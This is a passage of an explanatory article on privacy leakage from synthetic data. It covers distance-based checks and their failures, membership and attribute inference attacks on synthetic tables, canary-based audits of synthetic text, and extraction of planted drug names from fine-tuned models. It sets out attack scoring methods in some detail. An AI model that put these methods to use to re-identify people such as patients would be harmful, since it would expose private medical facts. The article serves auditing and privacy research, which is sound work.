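Companies that sell synthetic data, and many academic papers, use a test called distance to closest record, which takes much less computation. The data holder keeps some real records away from the generator, then measures how far each synthetic record and each held-back record is from its nearest training record. The table passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the held-back ones are. The test usually compares the fifth percentile of each set of distances, to focus on the closest matches. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes another version, which measures the share of synthetic records that are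 nearer to a training record than to a held-back one. A share close to 50% counts as reassuring.

The clinic's ten incomes would pass the usual check. Held-back patients who earn $40,000 are at a distance of zero from the training data, while the invented incomes are scattered much more widely. The check detects copies, so it would miss this leak, which comes from the scatter.

Yao and colleagues found the same failure in a realistic table, a census dataset in which only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as a country of birth. The country appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables when CTGAN trained on that person's record, and in none when it trained without it. All of these tables passed the distance check, yet the attack on this person had an AUROC of 0.94. The check gives every column the same weight, so one revealing value among 15 columns hardly changes the distance. The synthetic people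 born in Holland were not the ones closest to the real person.

Yao and colleagues found the same problem when they paired three datasets with three generators and attacked 100 unusual people in each of the nine combinations. In seven of them, every synthetic table passed the distance check and two related checks, yet attacks on many of these people succeeded. For census data from England and Wales, 12% of the tables made with the Bayesian network failed at least one check, but the attack worked just as well on the tables that passed.

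Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that turns random noise into records step by step, also passed while leaking. On most of the tables, an attacker who saw only synthetic data identified more than 5% of the people in the training data with no false alarms. An attacker who also had the model identified more than 20% on all ten tables for one of the two diffusion models tested, and on more than half of the tables for the other. Each test had only 200 people from outside the training data, so "no false alarms" means a rate below 0.5%, a looser standard than the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

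Deleting synthetic records that exactly match real ones can make leakage worse, and the 2021 proposal warns users against it. An attacker who can generate a very large synthetic table can look for a combination of values that should be common but never appears. The filter must have removed it, so someone in the real data has exactly that combination.

Publishing the results of the checks also helps attackers. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reconstructed complete records of unusual people through repeated access to a generator and its scores. They note that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has stressed the need to protect outliers. A distance check can still catch a generator that mostly copies its training data, but a pass is weak evidence about any one person's risk.

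### Guessing a person's missing answers

Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has, but in many realistic cases the attacker knows only a few facts about someone and wants the rest. Stadler and colleagues also tested this kind of attack, and the results varied by column. The synthetic tables almost entirely hid how long an unusual patient had stayed in hospital. They added little protection for race, but at least for the patient the researchers examined closely, even the real data had given the attacker hardly any advantage.

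The best current comparison is *SoK*, by Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), whose attacks won first place in a 2025 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They tried 14 attacks on the output of 13 methods for protecting data, using five datasets. The attacker has the published table and 3 to 16 facts about the target, but knows nothing about the generator and has no other real records. The simplest kind of attack trains a model on the synthetic table to predict the unknown column from the known ones, then applies it to the known facts about the target.

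A raw success rate would make these attacks look better than they are. If ten out of 1,000 patients have HIV, guessing "no" for everyone is right 99% of the time. Golob and colleagues therefore weight each correct guess by how rare the true value is. Each of the 990 patients without HIV counts for 1,000/990, or about 1.01, and each of the ten with HIV counts for 1,000/10, or 100. The two groups then have the same total weight, so guessing "no" every time scores 50%.

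They also ran each attack on people who were not in the training data. Most of the success carried over to those people, so that part came from patterns in the population, like the guess about race in Lincoln County. But two tables that allowed equally good guesses about outsiders could differ eightfold in how much they revealed about the people in the training data.

The choice of generator affected the risk much more than the choice of attack. Methods that alter real records, by blanking out cells or swapping values, leaked the most. The diffusion model TabDDPM came next, and it mainly exposed people with rare combinations of characteristics. The differentially private generators spread the risk evenly. Their protection improved as ε fell below about 10. Above 10, raising ε a hundredfold added about one point to the attacker's score for most of these generators and at most 3.5 for any,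 because they were too simple to reproduce finer detail however little noise they added. This supports the argument that a generator can protect people by leaving out detail, although the protection isn't guaranteed without differential privacy.

Reconstruction and membership inference attacks gave conflicting results on about a third of the records. A clinic that tests for only one attack can miss patients exposed by the other.

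### How much a real attacker knows

Agency statisticians can reply that laboratory attackers know far more than real ones. An attacker who needs Varga's complete record to find out whether she is in a table already knows most of what the table could reveal. Knowing that someone is in a table may also be worthless. In *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data*, Little, Elliot and Allmendinger (2022) call detecting presence "vacuous" for census data. They consider re-identification "not meaningful" for fully synthetic records and instead measure how well an intruder can infer a sensitive value. Agencies already release random samples of real census records, usually under 10%, so the three researchers suggest asking what size of sample would carry the same risk as a synthetic file.

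The argument that a person's presence in the data reveals little is strong for a census, since nearly everyone is in it. It is weaker for a survey and fails for a clinic that treats one disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis.

The argument about knowledge depends on the attack, as this comparison shows.

| Test | What the attacker has | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | The person's full record, the generator's program, 10,000 similar real records | Presence, almost always correctly for one unusual patient |
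| Yao and colleagues, Bayesian network | The same kinds of knowledge, with 1,000 shadow models | Presence, noticeably better than chance for 200 people in 1,000 |
| Golob and colleagues | The published table and 3 to 16 facts about the person | Missing answers, mostly from patterns in the population |

Several researchers have tried attacks that need less information. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a collection of similar real records. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026), the largest test of an attacker with little knowledge, removed the need to know the generator. The attacker in that study has the published table, the person's record and a reference sample from the same population, which might come from public data or a paid survey.

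Ward's attack first estimates from the reference sample how common each kind of record is. It then adds the person's record to the sample, estimates again, and looks at the ten synthetic records closest to the person:

score = sum over the ten records of [log p(record, with the person added) − log p(record, without)]

Here p is the estimated density, or how common such a record should be. Adding one person to the sample makes a noticeable difference only where there are few others. The score is therefore high when synthetic records cluster around someone who has few similar people in the population. The clinic's high earner would be such a person, though the clinic's crude normal curve would rarely generate a synthetic patient nearby.

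Ward ran this attack and eight others on 1,525 synthetic tables, which he had made from 35 datasets with nine generators. His attack had the highest AUROC on 38.6% of the tables, more than twice the share of any other. No attack was always best, which Ward and Wang (2025) had also found in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*. A real attacker doesn't know which records were in the training data, so they can't check which attack works best and must choose one in advance, though Ward and Wang showed that combining several gives steadier results.

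In the 100 tables with the most leakage, Ward's attack had an average AUROC of 0.589. It identified 5.1% of the people in the training data with no false alarms, and 21.1% at a false positive rate of 10%. These figures are modest and may be partly luck, because picking the top 100 out of 1,525 favours lucky results. The smallest dataset had 522 records, which left about 52 people from the training data to test. But Ward chose his targets at random, and averages over random people are a poor guide to the risk for the few who are most unusual.

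Ward argues for assuming the weaker attacker because a company can defeat shadow models by not disclosing its generator. Government agencies mostly cannot keep their generators secret, because researchers need to know how the agency made the data. The Census Bureau, for example, has described the SIPP generator in published reports. But Raab reports that few agencies have released fully synthetic files outside secure settings, except for use in developing code.

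The Holland example seems to answer the objection best, since anyone can read a column of countries. But the result depends on the dataset from which the researchers drew their alternatives containing only one person born in the Netherlands. Many people born there lived in the United States in 1994, so a real reader of the table would learn that one of them was in the data, but would need some other reason to think it was a particular person. At Varga's clinic that reason is easy to find, because the town may have only one ferry pilot.

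The agencies are right that the most alarming figures describe very well-informed attackers. Golob's attacker is realistic and mostly learns about groups, while Ward's needs more information and still gains only a little on average. Neither result rules out serious exposure for someone outsiders already know to be unusual. The Census Bureau's tests of the SIPP file don't rule it out either, because they measured matching rather than whether one person's presence changed the table.

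### Linked tables and tables written by language models

Most of these tests use one table with one row per person. A hospital database has separate tables for patients, visits and prescriptions, so one patient may have dozens of rows. Ward shows that attacking each table separately underestimates what the whole database reveals, because identifying one prescription as real also identifies the patient and visits linked to it. In examples he built to show this, attacks on single tables did no better than chance, while an attack on all of a patient's linked records was almost always right. He found the same weakness, though less extreme, in current generators trained on real databases.

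Language models can also write tables, producing each row as a line of text. They tend to memorise strings of digits, and ordinary attacks on tables do not detect this. Suppose a patient's bill was $18,347.62 and a synthetic row shows $98,347.62. The amounts are $80,000 apart, but the text differs by one character. Ward built an attack that counts the character changes needed to turn one row into another, and looks for synthetic rows only a few changes away from a known person's row. It needs only the synthetic table and that row.

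This attack identified the people in the training data almost perfectly for some generators. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, leaked heavily on some datasets after the researchers showed it real rows and asked for more, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini leaked relatively little. The attack found no leak in tables from CTGAN, which handles numbers as quantities, not text. Ward and his colleagues reduced the leak by making the language model less certain of each digit as it writes, with little loss in the quality of the tables.

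## What synthetic text reveals about the records behind it

Suppose the hospital publishes 100,000 synthetic notes, deletes the generator and gives outsiders no access to the target model. Ines Varga's insurer has a copy of her referral letter and wants to know whether her records were among the real ones behind the notes. With a synthetic table, the insurer could compare averages and correlations. Free text has no columns, so the insurer needs another way to compute a score for her letter from the 100,000 notes.

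### Two ways to score a passage

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that score a canary, which stands in for Varga's letter, using only the synthetic text.

The first measures similarity:

1. Compare the canary with every synthetic passage. One version uses the share of words that the two have in common. Another uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
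2. Keep the 25 closest passages.
3. Average their similarity to the canary. A high average suggests that the canary was in the training data.

The second method builds a tiny language model from the synthetic text by counting which words follow which, then works out how probable the canary is under those counts. For a word w₂ that comes after a word w₁,

P(w₂ | w₁) = (C(w₁ w₂) + 1) / (C(w₁) + V)

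Here C(w₁ w₂) is the number of times the pair occurs in the synthetic text, C(w₁) is the number of times w₁ occurs with any word after it, and V is the number of different words. Adding 1 gives pairs that never occur a probability above zero. The canary's score is the product of the probabilities of all its word pairs.

Suppose the canary is "patient pilots a ferry" and the corpus has two sentences, "patient pilots a bus" and "patient repairs a ferry", which contain six different words. "Patient" occurs twice, once before "pilots", so that pair has a probability of (1 + 1)/(2 + 6), or 2/8. "Pilots a" has a probability of 2/7 and "a ferry" 2/8, so the canary's probability is 1/56. If the two sentences were "patient drives a bus" and "patient repairs a car", none of the canary's pairs would occur, and its probability would be 1/8 × 1/6 × 1/8, or 1/384. The first corpus makes the canary about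 seven times more probable, although neither sentence copies it.

Ordinary phrases score well in any corpus, so Meeus and colleagues trained four more generators, two with the canary and two without, to correct for this. They produced a synthetic corpus from each and divided the canary's score by its average over the four. The attacker must know a lot to do this, including the rest of the private dataset and the training recipe. A hospital testing its own release would have that knowledge, though the insurer would not.

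### Traces without copying

The team fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on news articles. They added about half of 1,000 canaries to each training set, repeating each one 12 times. They then had each model write as many new texts as the real dataset contained. The table shows the AUROC of each attack for several kinds of canary.

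| Attack | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, shared words | 0.55–0.60 | 0.55–0.59 |
| Similarity, embeddings | 0.53–0.59 | 0.51–0.57 |
| Word pairs | 0.62–0.74 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Access to the generator itself | 0.91–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the word-pair attack detected between 4% and 10% of the planted canaries. Withholding the generator helped a great deal, since a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the generator.

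The word-pair attack probably beat the similarity measures because the generator almost never copied a canary. In one test with 50-word canaries, the synthetic text contained an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs if the canary had been in the training data, and 28.0 if it had not. Runs of eight words hardly ever appeared in either case, so a hospital that searched its synthetic notes for copied sentences would have missed this difference.

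Generators can copy passages that are repeated often enough in their training data. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes a test with five planted canaries containing details such as names, addresses and dates of birth, each repeated 100 times in the training notes. When the generator was trained without differential privacy, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes.

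Canaries that work well for testing a model are poor for testing its output. Auditors who can query a model usually plant text that looks nothing like the other records, such as strings of random words. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that stranger canaries were easier to detect with access to the generator, but found them harder to detect from the synthetic text alone, where the word-pair attack did no better than chance on nearly random strings. The generator had memorised these strings, but it doesn't reproduce them when asked for a film review.

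The team therefore tried canaries that begin with words from a real record and continue with unusual ones. On film reviews, canaries with a 30-word real opening gave an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries with no real opening and 0.74 for real reviews. On news articles, the best mixture reached 0.72, compared with 0.69 for canaries with no real opening and 0.68 for real articles. With about 500 canaries on each side, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance, so only the improvement from 0.67 to 0.76 is convincing. Varga's letter resembles the mixed canaries because it is mostly standard medical prose with a few details that no other letter has.

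### A language model as the attacker

A record can also make certain topics or phrases slightly more common across a whole corpus, and counting pairs of neighbouring words will miss most of these changes. Mitchell and colleagues, the Google team that worked on the Enron emails, built an attack to detect them.

They also replaced the canaries that had a real opening with ones that contain no private text. They asked an instruction-following version of Gemma 3, the model they were going to fine-tune, for a realistic internal email from an American energy company around 2000. They then raised the temperature, which makes a model choose improbable words more often. At a temperature of 0.8, the result is an ordinary message about a late propane delivery. At 2, the email begins normally and breaks down into nonsense, and at 3 it is mostly a jumble of different scripts.

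The attack has four steps:

1. Generate 100,000 synthetic emails from the fine-tuned generator.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original Gemma model on those emails. This copy is the attack model.
3. Score each canary by log P(canary | attack model) − log P(canary | original model).
4. Check whether the canaries that were in the generator's training data score higher than those that were not.

The table shows the share of planted canaries that each attack caught at a false positive rate of 1%, so random guessing would catch 1%. The word-pair attack here did not use the correction from extra generators, which would have strengthened both attacks.

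| Canary | Copies in the training data | Word pairs | Attack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated at temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 10 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Real emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Generated at temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

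With ten copies, the attack model identified real emails about nine times as often as the word-pair attack did. With three copies, the attack model was only slightly better than guessing. Most records in a hospital archive occur once, apart from the histories that doctors copy from note to note.

The team also tested reconstruction by giving the attack model the first 50 tokens of a canary and having it write the next ten. They counted the endings that matched the original exactly or within a few edits. Because some endings are easy to guess, they subtracted the number of such matches for canaries that had never been in the training data. The attack model completed significantly more of the planted canaries, and did best with those generated at a temperature of 0.8. It had no access to the private emails except through the synthetic ones, just as a target model that a hospital fine-tunes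 on synthetic text has no access to the original records except through that text.

These results come from one email archive and one size of synthetic corpus. A larger corpus might leak more, because each extra email is another sample from the generator.

### Real disclosures and chance matches

Canaries measure what happens to made-up records. A hospital may also want to know whether real telephone numbers or diagnoses have leaked into its synthetic notes. It can search the notes for details that belong to one patient, but some of those details will appear by coincidence. For example, a generator that has learned the local area code will eventually produce someone's real number by chance.

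Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, separate the two with a control group:

1. Assign each real record at random to a training half or a held-out half.
2. Make the synthetic data from the training half only.
3. List the details that occur in just one real record. The team used personal identifiers and exact sequences of 11 to 20 words. For meaning, which has no exact matches, they took the 5% of records least like any other and measured how close the synthetic text came to them.
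4. Count how many of the listed details reappear in the synthetic data, separately for each half.

The generator never had access to the held-out half, so a match there is a coincidence, which the team calls a phantom disclosure. A detail can also appear because, before the fine-tuning, the underlying model was trained on public web text that included it. The held-out half controls for this too, so nobody has to work out why a detail appeared.

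In one test, a small Gemma model fine-tuned on half of a set of invented financial documents wrote 100,000 new ones. These contained 763 unique identifiers from the original set, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half. The held-out matches are coincidences, and because the halves are about the same size, roughly 271 of the training matches should be too. That leaves about 220 real disclosures.

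The same counts give a lower bound on ε. Under an ε limit, having a record in the training data can make a match at most e^ε times more likely, so on average at most e^ε matches can fall in the training half for each one in the held-out half. If A is the share of matches in the training half, minus a margin for luck, then

ε ≥ ln(A / (1 − A))

In the example, the share is 492/763, or 64.5%. The margin lowers it to 59.0%, and ln(0.59/0.41) is 0.36, so the generator cannot have satisfied differential privacy with an ε below 0.36.

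A second version of the test works person by person, flagging every record that the synthetic text seems to match and counting how many of the flagged records come from the training half. The table gives the highest lower bound on ε from that version across the three kinds of detail. The team tried rewriting on all six datasets and fine-tuning on three. For rewriting, they told Google's Gemini 3 Flash to avoid copying exact sentences and to leave out personal identifiers.

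| Dataset | Rewriting | Fine-tuned generator | Fine-tuned with DP-SGD, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times reader comments | 5.28 | – | – |
| Tweets | 5.01 | – | – |
| LinkedIn job postings | 2.73 | – | – |
| Invented financial documents | 2.04 | 3.24 | 0 |
| Invented people's online posts | 1.65 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Invented people's profiles | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0 |

Rewriting the records leaked information about them in every dataset. In the job postings, 116 of the 121 identifiers that appeared in the rewritten text came from the training half. The reader comments leaked mainly through their meaning. For example, the rewrite of a comment about football clubs that drug traffickers had owned changed the wording but still named the clubs and the traffickers. For the most unusual comments, similarity of meaning alone distinguished training records from held-out ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The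 word-pair attack with planted canaries scored 0.51 on the same rewritten comments.

The financial documents from the generator trained with DP-SGD contained 13,693 word sequences that occurred in only one real record. Of these, 7,269 were in the training half and 6,424 in the held-out half, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Here too, an auditor without the held-out half as a control group might have reported thousands of leaks.

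This audit requires the real records, so an outsider cannot run it. A hospital can run it easily, since it needs no canaries, no access to the generator and no extra models, but the hospital must keep some real records out of the generator's training data.

### Why a low score is not a ceiling

Each of these audits gives only a lower bound on how much a release leaks. A bound of 3.24 means that the true ε is at least 3.24, with the usual 5% chance of error, but it could be 30. A bound of zero doesn't show that a release is safe, for the same reason that the Census Bureau's failed matching tests could not show that the SIPP file was safe.

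Mitchell and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration. An auditor who tested their 100,000 emails with word pairs would have detected 1.5% of the temperature-2 canaries, hardly more than by guessing, and might have approved the release. The attack model detected 32.7% from the same emails.

Amin and colleagues found no matching identifiers or word sequences in the profiles written by the DP-SGD generator. The older canary test still gave a weak but statistically significant signal on that generator, with an AUROC of 0.56.

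A result of zero can also come from too few independent cases. Among the rewritten reader comments, 1,358 of the 1,368 matching word sequences came from the training half, yet the first version of the test could not rule out coincidence. The size of its margin implies that nearly all the matches came from a handful of comments, which could all have landed in the training half by luck.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which tests a prompt-based generator, notes that a tight audit takes many repeated runs and is expensive for a system in production. Even a strong canary result is little evidence about any one patient, because it comes from a made-up record planted several times.

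### Fine-tuned generators and prompted ones

Instead of fine-tuning a generator, a hospital can show an ordinary language model a few real notes and ask for new ones in the same style. This doesn't change the model's weights, so notes left out of the prompt cannot leak through the model. However, the model can copy details from the notes in the prompt into its output.

Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, used this method on 62,901 usable notes about 1,681 clients of an American agency that helps people with housing. A model on their own computers extracted facts from the notes, and the team generated invented clients from the resulting statistics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote case notes for each invented client, using a few real notes as style examples. These examples came from a pool of 146 notes with names and other identifiers removed.

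In the check for copying, overlap with the examples stayed within the limits the team had set in advance. Of 210,039 different ten-word sequences in the synthetic notes, 13 also occurred in the real archive. A membership test detected no signal. These results are good, but the method has no formal privacy guarantee, and the membership test was a simple one based on nearest neighbours. The method also sends real notes to an outside company, which fine-tuning on the hospital's own computers avoids.

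*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct comparison. It used real records that appeared only once in the training data, which is closer to Varga's situation than repeated canaries are. The four datasets were hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and European Union legislation. One generator was fine-tuned on the private records. The second was prompted without private examples and steered towards statistics from the private records. The third added a correction, computed from the records, to a frozen model's internal signals.

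Without differential privacy, the fine-tuned generator leaked far more than the other two. On three of the datasets, the best attack on unusual records had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 and caught 34% to 61% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. An attacker with only the synthetic text and the target record did almost as well as one who could also run the generator. Randomly chosen records were about as exposed as unusual ones. The discharge summaries leaked less, with an AUROC of 0.64, but the AUROC was 0.77 for patients with at least eight conditions.

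For the prompted and steered generators, the best AUROC was mostly around 0.6, and adding differential privacy barely changed it. This may be due to chance, though Sun and colleagues interpret it as a small leak that persists. Each figure is the best of 32 measures, chosen after seeing the results on 100 synthetic datasets. With so few datasets, a useless measure would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.05, so the best of 32 could reach 0.6 by luck.

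One of their results for the fine-tuned generator supports this suspicion. With differential privacy at ε = 0.5, the attack on financial news identified 16% of the records at a false positive rate of 5%. The guarantee allows at most about 8%, or 14% if replacing one record with another counts as two changes. Either luck inflated the figure or the software did not provide the guaranteed privacy. The leak from the fine-tuned generator without differential privacy is much too large to be luck, and an attack that had to choose its measures in advance still had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79.

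Prompting from statistics or a few redacted examples appears to leak much less into the text than ordinary fine-tuning does, but this does not hold for every prompt that contains private data. Rewriting puts every real record into a prompt, and in the audit by Amin and colleagues it had a higher lower bound on leakage than fine-tuning on two of the three datasets where they tried both. The advantage also depends on attackers being unable to query the prompted model directly. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) found that when they can, examples in a prompt are much easier to detect than fine-tuning data, even when the two models are similarly accurate.

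A hospital can add a filter that blocks sensitive words while the model writes. In *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025), the prompt contains three real documents, each with a list of its sensitive values, followed by a list of invented values for the new document. The filter blocks the words on the three real lists, so the model can't copy any value that a person or program has marked as sensitive. But if the lists contain only names and telephone numbers, the model can still write about a ferry pilot with hairy cell leukaemia.

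## What a model fine-tuned on synthetic text reveals

A hospital can keep its synthetic notes private and give outsiders only the target model it fine-tuned on them. Ines Varga's insurer then could not search the notes for traces of her letter. It could only question the model or, if the hospital licenses the weights, compute the probability the model assigns to any sentence about her. The most direct evidence on what such a model reveals comes from an October 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, of Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI. They planted invented drug names in patient records, trained the same models on those records in different ways, and measured how easily the names could be extracted.

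### Six ways to train on the same records

Each of the team's 5,000 simulated records has a name, address, social security number, date of birth, diagnoses and medicines. They made each of the 100 canaries by changing a simulated patient's identity and adding an invented drug to the end of the medicine list. They split the canaries into five groups of 20 and included 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 copies of each record, depending on the group. These copies made up 2,340 of the 7,340 training records, a far larger share than any one kind of repeated note would have in a hospital archive.

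The target models were Qwen3.5-4B-Base, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b. The team kept an untrained copy of each for comparison and tried six methods:

- direct fine-tuning on the records as they were
- identifier removal, in which a program called OpenAI Privacy Filter replaces names, addresses, telephone numbers and the like with placeholders
- Goldfish, a training method that ignores about a quarter of the tokens when it corrects the model's predictions, so that the model never practises a whole passage
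- DP-SGD with ε = 8
- rewriting that keeps every medical fact
- privacy-aware rewriting, which swaps rare details for fictional ones

For the last two, they compared a strong commercial model, GPT-5.5, with the small Qwen3.5-4B.

The main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If a text has n tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

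If the invented drug name "Mabsartinib" splits into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the chance that it writes the whole name is their product, 0.008, and the perplexity is 5. If each token had a probability of one in 10,000, the chance would be one in a trillion and the perplexity 10,000. A low perplexity on a planted drug name therefore means a leak.

Zhao and colleagues measured this in a verbatim test, in which the model continues the patient's record, and a semantic test, in which it answers a question such as which medicine beginning with M the patient took. They also used perplexity to measure capability, but there a low value is good because it means the model has learned what patient records generally look like. They computed it for complete records of patients who were not in the training data, and for the last medicine in each of those records.

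### How often the models produced the drug

After direct fine-tuning, Qwen wrote the invented drug 16% of the time if the record appeared once in the training data and 99% of the time if it appeared 64 times. The larger model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote it about once in 37,000 attempts with one copy of the record and 69% of the time with 64 copies.

The team also computed exposure by ranking each planted drug against 6,300 other invented names. The maximum exposure is 12.62 bits, and random ranks would average about 1.44 bits. The table shows how many planted drugs ranked first and the average exposure over all 100 canaries.

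| Method | Ranked first: Qwen | Ranked first: gpt-oss | Exposure: Qwen | Exposure: gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 86% | 73% | 12.22 | 10.98 |
| Identifier removal | 87% | 68% | 12.16 | 10.76 |
| Goldfish | 53% | 37% | 10.38 | 8.90 |
| Rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% | 7.85 | 4.91 |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% | 6.94 | 4.03 |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% | 6.86 | 4.46 |
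| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% | 2.21 | 1.71 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 1.49 | 1.39 |

Models that leaked more were generally more capable. Direct fine-tuning gave the best predictions on new patients, and the model trained with DP-SGD did worse than most of the other trained models. Privacy-aware rewriting came close to direct fine-tuning on both capability measures and leaked far less, so Zhao and colleagues consider it the best overall compromise. Both measures only test how well a model predicts simulated records that all follow one template, so they are weak evidence of how well it would write discharge letters.

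### Two defences that left the drug in place

Removing identifiers hardly protected the drug names. Qwen still wrote the drug 7% of the time after training on one copy of a record and 94% of the time after 64 copies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that placeholders may even make the rest of a record easier to learn by making records more alike.

The program failed because it searches for identifiers, which don't include drugs. The team followed one canary, a fictional 29-year-old called Lenora Daugherty, through every method. Identifier removal took out her name, address and social security number but left her date of birth, all her medicines and a list of 29 problems that included a miscarriage, heart bypass surgery and a criminal record. Very few women of 29 have had bypass surgery, so an acquaintance could recognise her without the name.

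The verbatim test showed the same thing. The prompt contained each patient's real name, which the model had not seen in training, but the diagnoses and medicines that followed were enough for the model to name the drug. Removed identifiers may also be recoverable. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites attacks that reconstruct redacted names from the surrounding text with high accuracy.

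Goldfish protected some drugs and not others. Qwen's chance of writing the drug levelled off at 30% to 40% as the number of copies grew, because Goldfish ignores the same tokens in every identical copy. A name with no ignored token gets no protection. If Goldfish ignores a quarter of all tokens, a three-token name has a 42% chance (0.75³) of having no ignored token and a four-token name has a 32% chance (0.75⁴), which would explain the plateau.

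### Why the rewriting model matters

When GPT-5.5 rewrote Daugherty's record without the privacy instruction, it kept her name, social security number and invented drug. Even so, the target model's chance of producing a planted drug fell to between one in a billion and one in a thousand. This may be partly because the rewritten records had new wording and layout, while the test still began with the original wording. An attacker who imitated the rewritten style might extract more from the model.

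The semantic test partly guards against this because it does not depend on the record's wording. The two tests agreed fairly well across all methods, with correlations of about 0.85. But among the methods that leaked most, those with a verbatim perplexity below 100, the correlation fell to 0.39 for Qwen and 0.05 for gpt-oss-20b, so small differences between these methods on one test are weak evidence of which leaks more.

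With the privacy instruction and GPT-5.5, the model was no more likely to output the typical canary than a model that had never trained on the records. However, five of the 100 drugs still ranked first with Qwen, and one in the group with 16 copies came out 0.5% of the time, while the next most likely in that group had a chance of about one in 100 billion.

Repetition probably contributes to such failures. The team had the rewriting model process every copy separately, so a record with 64 copies gives it 64 chances to miss a detail. If it missed a detail 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of the 64 rewritten copies contained it would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. Varga faces the same risk because her doctors copy her history from note to note.

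The same instruction worked much less well with a weaker rewriting model. When Qwen3.5-4B did the rewriting, 24% of the drugs still ranked first. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, later versions consistently gave better protection. A hospital therefore has to choose between sending its real notes to an outside company with a strong model and running a weaker one on its own computers. GPT-5.5's rewrites gave stronger protection than Qwen's but produced somewhat less capable target models.

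Zhao and colleagues tried several refinements, with modest results:

- Letting the rewriting model reason before it wrote generally gave a better balance than no reasoning, but more reasoning did not reliably help.
- Summarising each record and then expanding the summary into a new record gave similar or lower capability and no consistent gain in privacy.
- Five different rewrites of each record, used once each, did no better than one rewrite used five times.

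They also tested whether a hospital could judge the rewrites before training anything. Another OpenAI model compared each original record with its rewrite and scored the privacy and the quality. Its privacy scores ranked the rewriting methods in nearly the same order as the measured leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, rewrites with higher quality scores tended to produce less capable models, with a correlation of −0.64.

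### What the canaries could not show

An invented drug is about the easiest rare detail for a rewriting model to spot. Many revealing details are ordinary on their own and distinctive only in combination, like Varga's job and her illness. In GPT-5.5's privacy-aware version of Daugherty's record, she is a 42-year-old called Melissa Hart with a new address, and the drug is gone. But all 29 problems remain in the same order, mostly unchanged. The bypass surgery has become a less invasive heart procedure, and the criminal record has become a "history of legal involvement". None of the team's privacy measures would count this as a leak, because they only track the drug. Amin and colleagues, who compared meanings as well as words, found that rewritten text leaked in all six of their datasets.

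DP-SGD does not require anyone to recognise the sensitive detail. At every level of repetition, Qwen's chance of producing the drug stayed below one in 100 billion, the same as for the untrained model. The formal guarantee covered single records, so for a patient with 64 identical copies the limit rises from ε = 8 to 512, which is too high to guarantee anything. Even so, this test could not extract the drug from the model. Rewriting has no formal guarantee, even for a patient with one record.

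The study's other limits mostly affect how far its numbers carry over to a hospital:

- The patients were simulated, and the secret was always a drug name at the end of the record.
- The team ran everything with one random seed, and each level of repetition had only 20 canaries. The groups also differed in difficulty, since the untrained models already found the drugs in one group harder to predict than the others.
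- The attacker in the verbatim test has the patient's whole record except one medicine. The semantic test needs only the name and the drug's first letter.
- There was no membership inference test, so the study does not show how often the insurer could confirm that Varga's letter was in the data while wrongly flagging very few other people.
- The team did not test notes sampled from a generator that had itself trained on the records.

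They also trained with only one technique, LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, so the low leakage they found may not persist if a hospital trains all the weights on rewritten notes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, fine-tuned on a set of news summaries. The attack detected 82.6% of the training examples after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA. Models trained with LoRA can still leak, however. Segal and colleagues cite attacks on LoRA models with an AUROC of about 0.77, and the direct fine-tuning that made Qwen write the drug 99% of the time also used LoRA.

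### How a signal passes from generator to target model

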